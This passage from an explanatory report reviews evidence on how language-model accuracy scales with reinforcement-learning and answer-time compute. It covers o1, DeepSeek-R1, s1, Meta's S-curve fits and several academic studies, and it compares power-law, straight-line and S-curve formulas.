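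If compute were all that mattered, a four-month lag would correspond to about a 1.7-fold difference in compute, given Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year. The estimated differences are much larger, which suggests that open-weight developers had very effective methods. Grok 4 also suggests that compute is not all that matters, since some observers quoted by Transformer suspected that it lacked improvements other labs had made. Closed labs therefore probably did not have a secret pretraining method that gave them a large and lasting lead. The scores do not show whether open-weight developers found their methods themselves, read about them, or trained on the output of closed models.

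The scores also do not confirm any particular scaling law. A scaling law describes how one training recipe performs at several compute budgets, while the index compares many recipes, mostly at one budget each and after later stages of training. Open-weight developers could stay four months behind because their models' loss falls with compute at the same rate as that of closed labs' models, or because it falls more slowly but they keep adopting better methods. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the losses of smaller models trained with the same recipes, which open-weight developers seldom release.

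## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers also use growing amounts of compute after pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning before each answer. Open studies support their claim that accuracy rises with both kinds of compute, but differ on which formula describes the rise and where accuracy levels off.

### Learning from marked answers

Studies of how reinforcement learning scales mostly use problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the right ones more probable. In GRPO, a widely used method, the adjustment for each attempt depends on this quantity:

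(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and the standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. The benefit of more training therefore depends on how well the problems' difficulty suits the model.

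Extra computation at answer time does not change the model. The model can use it to write a longer chain of reasoning, or to answer the same question many times and submit its most common answer.

These studies usually measure accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a steady rise has to slow down eventually.

### OpenAI's charts for o1

OpenAI's September 2024 charts show o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, rising with both training and test-time compute. Both charts plot compute on a logarithmic axis with no absolute values. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that steady gains on such an axis require exponentially more compute. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the next 10 points require a hundred times the original amount.

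OpenAI did publish one comparison in which the ratio of compute is known. On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 74 percent with one answer per problem and 83 percent when its most common answer out of 64 was used. Using about 64 times the answering compute added 9 points, or 1.5 points per doubling. It reached 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers, but some of that gain may come from the scoring function. These figures measure the effect of generating more answers, rather than the effect of longer thinking shown in the chart.

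### DeepSeek-R1's training curve

Four months later, a competitor published the first detailed account of such training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which was trained from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, without first studying worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers also grew steadily longer, although the reward depended only on correctness and format.

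The result is good evidence that accuracy rises with this kind of training, but it provides little evidence about how accuracy scales with compute. DeepSeek plotted accuracy against training steps, and later steps take more compute than early ones because the answers are longer. DeepSeek also changed the training setup at step 8,200 by doubling the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

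### Making a model think for longer

The first open test of o1's other chart, which showed gains from longer reasoning, took very little compute. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *s1* that many teams had tried to replicate o1 but none had openly reproduced a clear gain of this kind. Their mostly academic team trained an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours.

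The team then shortened the model's reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or lengthened it by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. Accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning but levelled off by the time the team had blocked the marker six times. Blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The best-known result, a rise from 50 to 57 percent on AIME, amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. The method also added two correct answers out of 500 on a broader mathematics test and six out of 198 on graduate-level science questions. All three gains are small, and the check is not fully independent of the closed labs because Google's Gemini generated the reasoning in the training examples. The team did not use reinforcement learning, so the study provides no evidence about o1's training chart.

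*EdgeBench* (2026) tracks five models' average scores on 134 tasks as the models work for longer. S-shaped curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below 1 point. This pattern holds for the average score, and the fit gets worse when fewer tasks are averaged. Hours of work are only a rough measure of compute.

### Meta's forecast of a longer run

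The most extensive open study of reinforcement-learning compute comes from Meta, with co-authors from several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

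R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling, the accuracy that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

In the largest experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. The team also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run of Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, to forecast the run up to 45,000.

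The main forecast was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. The published constants for that run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. The second half of the run could add only about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close. Meta also published the forecast together with the result, whereas Marin published its forecast for Delphi in advance.

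The run is more useful for choosing a formula, and for this recipe the S-curve was clearly a better guide than an ordinary power law. Fitted to the same data, the power law gave a ceiling of 100 percent, while the run leveled off near 65 percent. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74 percent but left the S-curve's at 64.5 percent.

### Ceiling and speed

Khatri and colleagues argue that developers should first look for choices that raise the ceiling and only then for choices that make learning faster. A method that learns quickly can look best in a short run and lose in a long one. These are the fitted values for four of their setups:

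| Setup | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Three repeated runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so differences of 3.5 points are probably real.

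The evidence on finer choices is less clear. The team first added improvements one at a time to a basic recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, and replacing the formula that turns rewards into adjustments also raised it substantially. But when the team removed each improvement from the finished recipe, the ceilings were all about the same, and the results differed mainly in speed.

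One explanation is that the improvements overlap, so removing any one of them from the finished recipe does little harm. Another is that the first set of experiments was too short to distinguish a low ceiling from slow learning. They lasted about 4,000 GPU-hours, by which point even the standard recipe had made only about 70 percent of its gain. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of how answer generation and training are scheduled. Its summary lists this choice among those that mainly affect speed, but an appendix lists it among the few that change the ceiling.

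### Straight lines and S-curves

OpenAI's charts suggest steady gains with the logarithm of compute, while Meta's study found a curve that levels off. Both descriptions can fit the same measurements. Suppose a model's accuracy follows an S-curve that starts at 20 percent, approaches 60 percent and reaches the halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. A team measures accuracy at five budgets from 250 to 4,000 GPU-hours and fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute:

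| GPU-hours | True S-curve | Straight line | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28.0% | 27.7% | −0.3 |
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.9% | +0.5 |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 46.1% | −0.5 |
| 4,000 | 52.0% | 52.3% | +0.3 |
| 8,000 | 55.6% | 58.4% | +2.8 |
| 16,000 | 57.6% | 64.5% | +6.9 |
| 64,000 | 59.4% | 76.8% | +17.4 |

Over the measured range, the two descriptions never differ by more than about half a point. On a test of 1,000 problems with one attempt at each, chance alone typically moves the score by 1.5 points, so the team could not tell which was right. At 16 times the largest measured budget, the straight line is 17 points too high.

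An experiment at Berkeley had a similar result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both formulas fitted the first 200 training steps very well. They then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The first model stayed closer to the straight line, while the second leveled off as the S-curve predicted. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but the first 200 steps gave little indication of which formula would fit the later steps better.

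The ceiling is also hard to estimate from a short run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a straight line as a local approximation to an S-curve because most of their runs were too short to identify its ceiling. A developer's straight line is therefore equally compatible with a ceiling just beyond the plotted range and one much further away.

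Even if the trend continues, progress depends on how fast compute grows. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, that growth must eventually slow to the rate of total training compute, about fourfold a year. If performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a fourfold increase brings 60 percent of the gain from a tenfold one.

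### Results across base models

Later studies tested whether the pattern depends on the model that enters reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and repeated each setup three times. They fitted a power law to the error rate:

log(error rate) = −k log C + E

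Here k is the rate of improvement, and E is a constant for each model size, not an irreducible loss. The team fitted the law to models with up to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The slope k rose with model size but leveled off above 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama model reached about 50 percent accuracy on the held-out problems, compared with 59 percent for the largest Qwen model.

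Tan's law has no ceiling below 100 percent, so it cannot hold for a run that levels off at 65 percent, as Meta's did. The two studies may cover different parts of the curve, since a power law can fit well while accuracy is still rising quickly. Tan's results support smooth improvement across two model families, but they are not evidence against a ceiling.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California San Diego and two other universities, examined how to allocate compute in reinforcement learning. It used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models from the Qwen and Llama families. For all three, the best number of attempts at each problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. That number and the point where it levelled off depended on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. Settings that helped on easy problems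 made training unstable on hard ones. A developer could use the trend from this study but would still have to measure the best settings for its own model and problems.

Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, varying the amount of pretraining before reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more pretraining data improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds for larger models, two developers using the same reinforcement-learning method should get different slopes whenever their pretraining differs.

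The base model also affects which problems a model learns to solve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared eighteen training runs on two base models, using up to 1,532 competition problems. Runs from the same base model mostly improved on the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation in improvement between the two base models was only 0.25.

### How independent the checks are

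Developers and academics both report that accuracy rises with reinforcement-learning compute:

| Study | Run by | Models trained | Formula for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Developer | DeepSeek-V3 | None |
| Khatri and colleagues | Developer, with academics | An 8-billion-parameter model and Llama 4 Scout | S-curve |
| Tan and colleagues | Universities and research institutes | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 | Power law in the error rate |
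| Cheng and colleagues, *IsoCompute Playbook* | Universities | Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 | S-curve |
| Shen and colleagues | Universities | Chess models and an OLMo 2 model | Straight line on a logarithmic axis |
| Cheng and colleagues, Berkeley | University | Qwen 3 | Both S-curve and straight line |

The academic teams have less commercial interest in the result, but their studies are not fully independent of one another. Most use Qwen models, GRPO and mathematics problems. If Qwen's pretraining made it unusually responsive to this kind of training, several studies would share the bias. The Llama and chess results make that an unlikely explanation for the basic finding.

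The studies do not yield a common exponent or ceiling. They measure compute in GPU-hours, FLOPs or numbers of attempts, and use different test problems, so most of their constants are not comparable. Even within Meta's study, the exponent B ranges from 1.09 to 2.44 across setups. These results make OpenAI's claim that o1 improved smoothly plausible, but outsiders cannot use them to estimate how far o1 was from its ceiling.

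The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In the Berkeley experiments, reinforcement learning usually raised the share of mathematics problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the Qwen model could rarely do, the first share rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and the second from 34 to 51 percent. Training compute can therefore reduce what a developer gains from sampling many answers, so the gains in o1's two charts are not necessarily additive.

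The evidence from mathematics also does not carry over easily to other tasks. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied two games at Google DeepMind. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they report laws that predicted performance at up to 100 times the compute. But the predictions worked only when the team ranked its agents against one another, and failed for the average game score. In one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. The team argues against expecting a scaling law in every environment.
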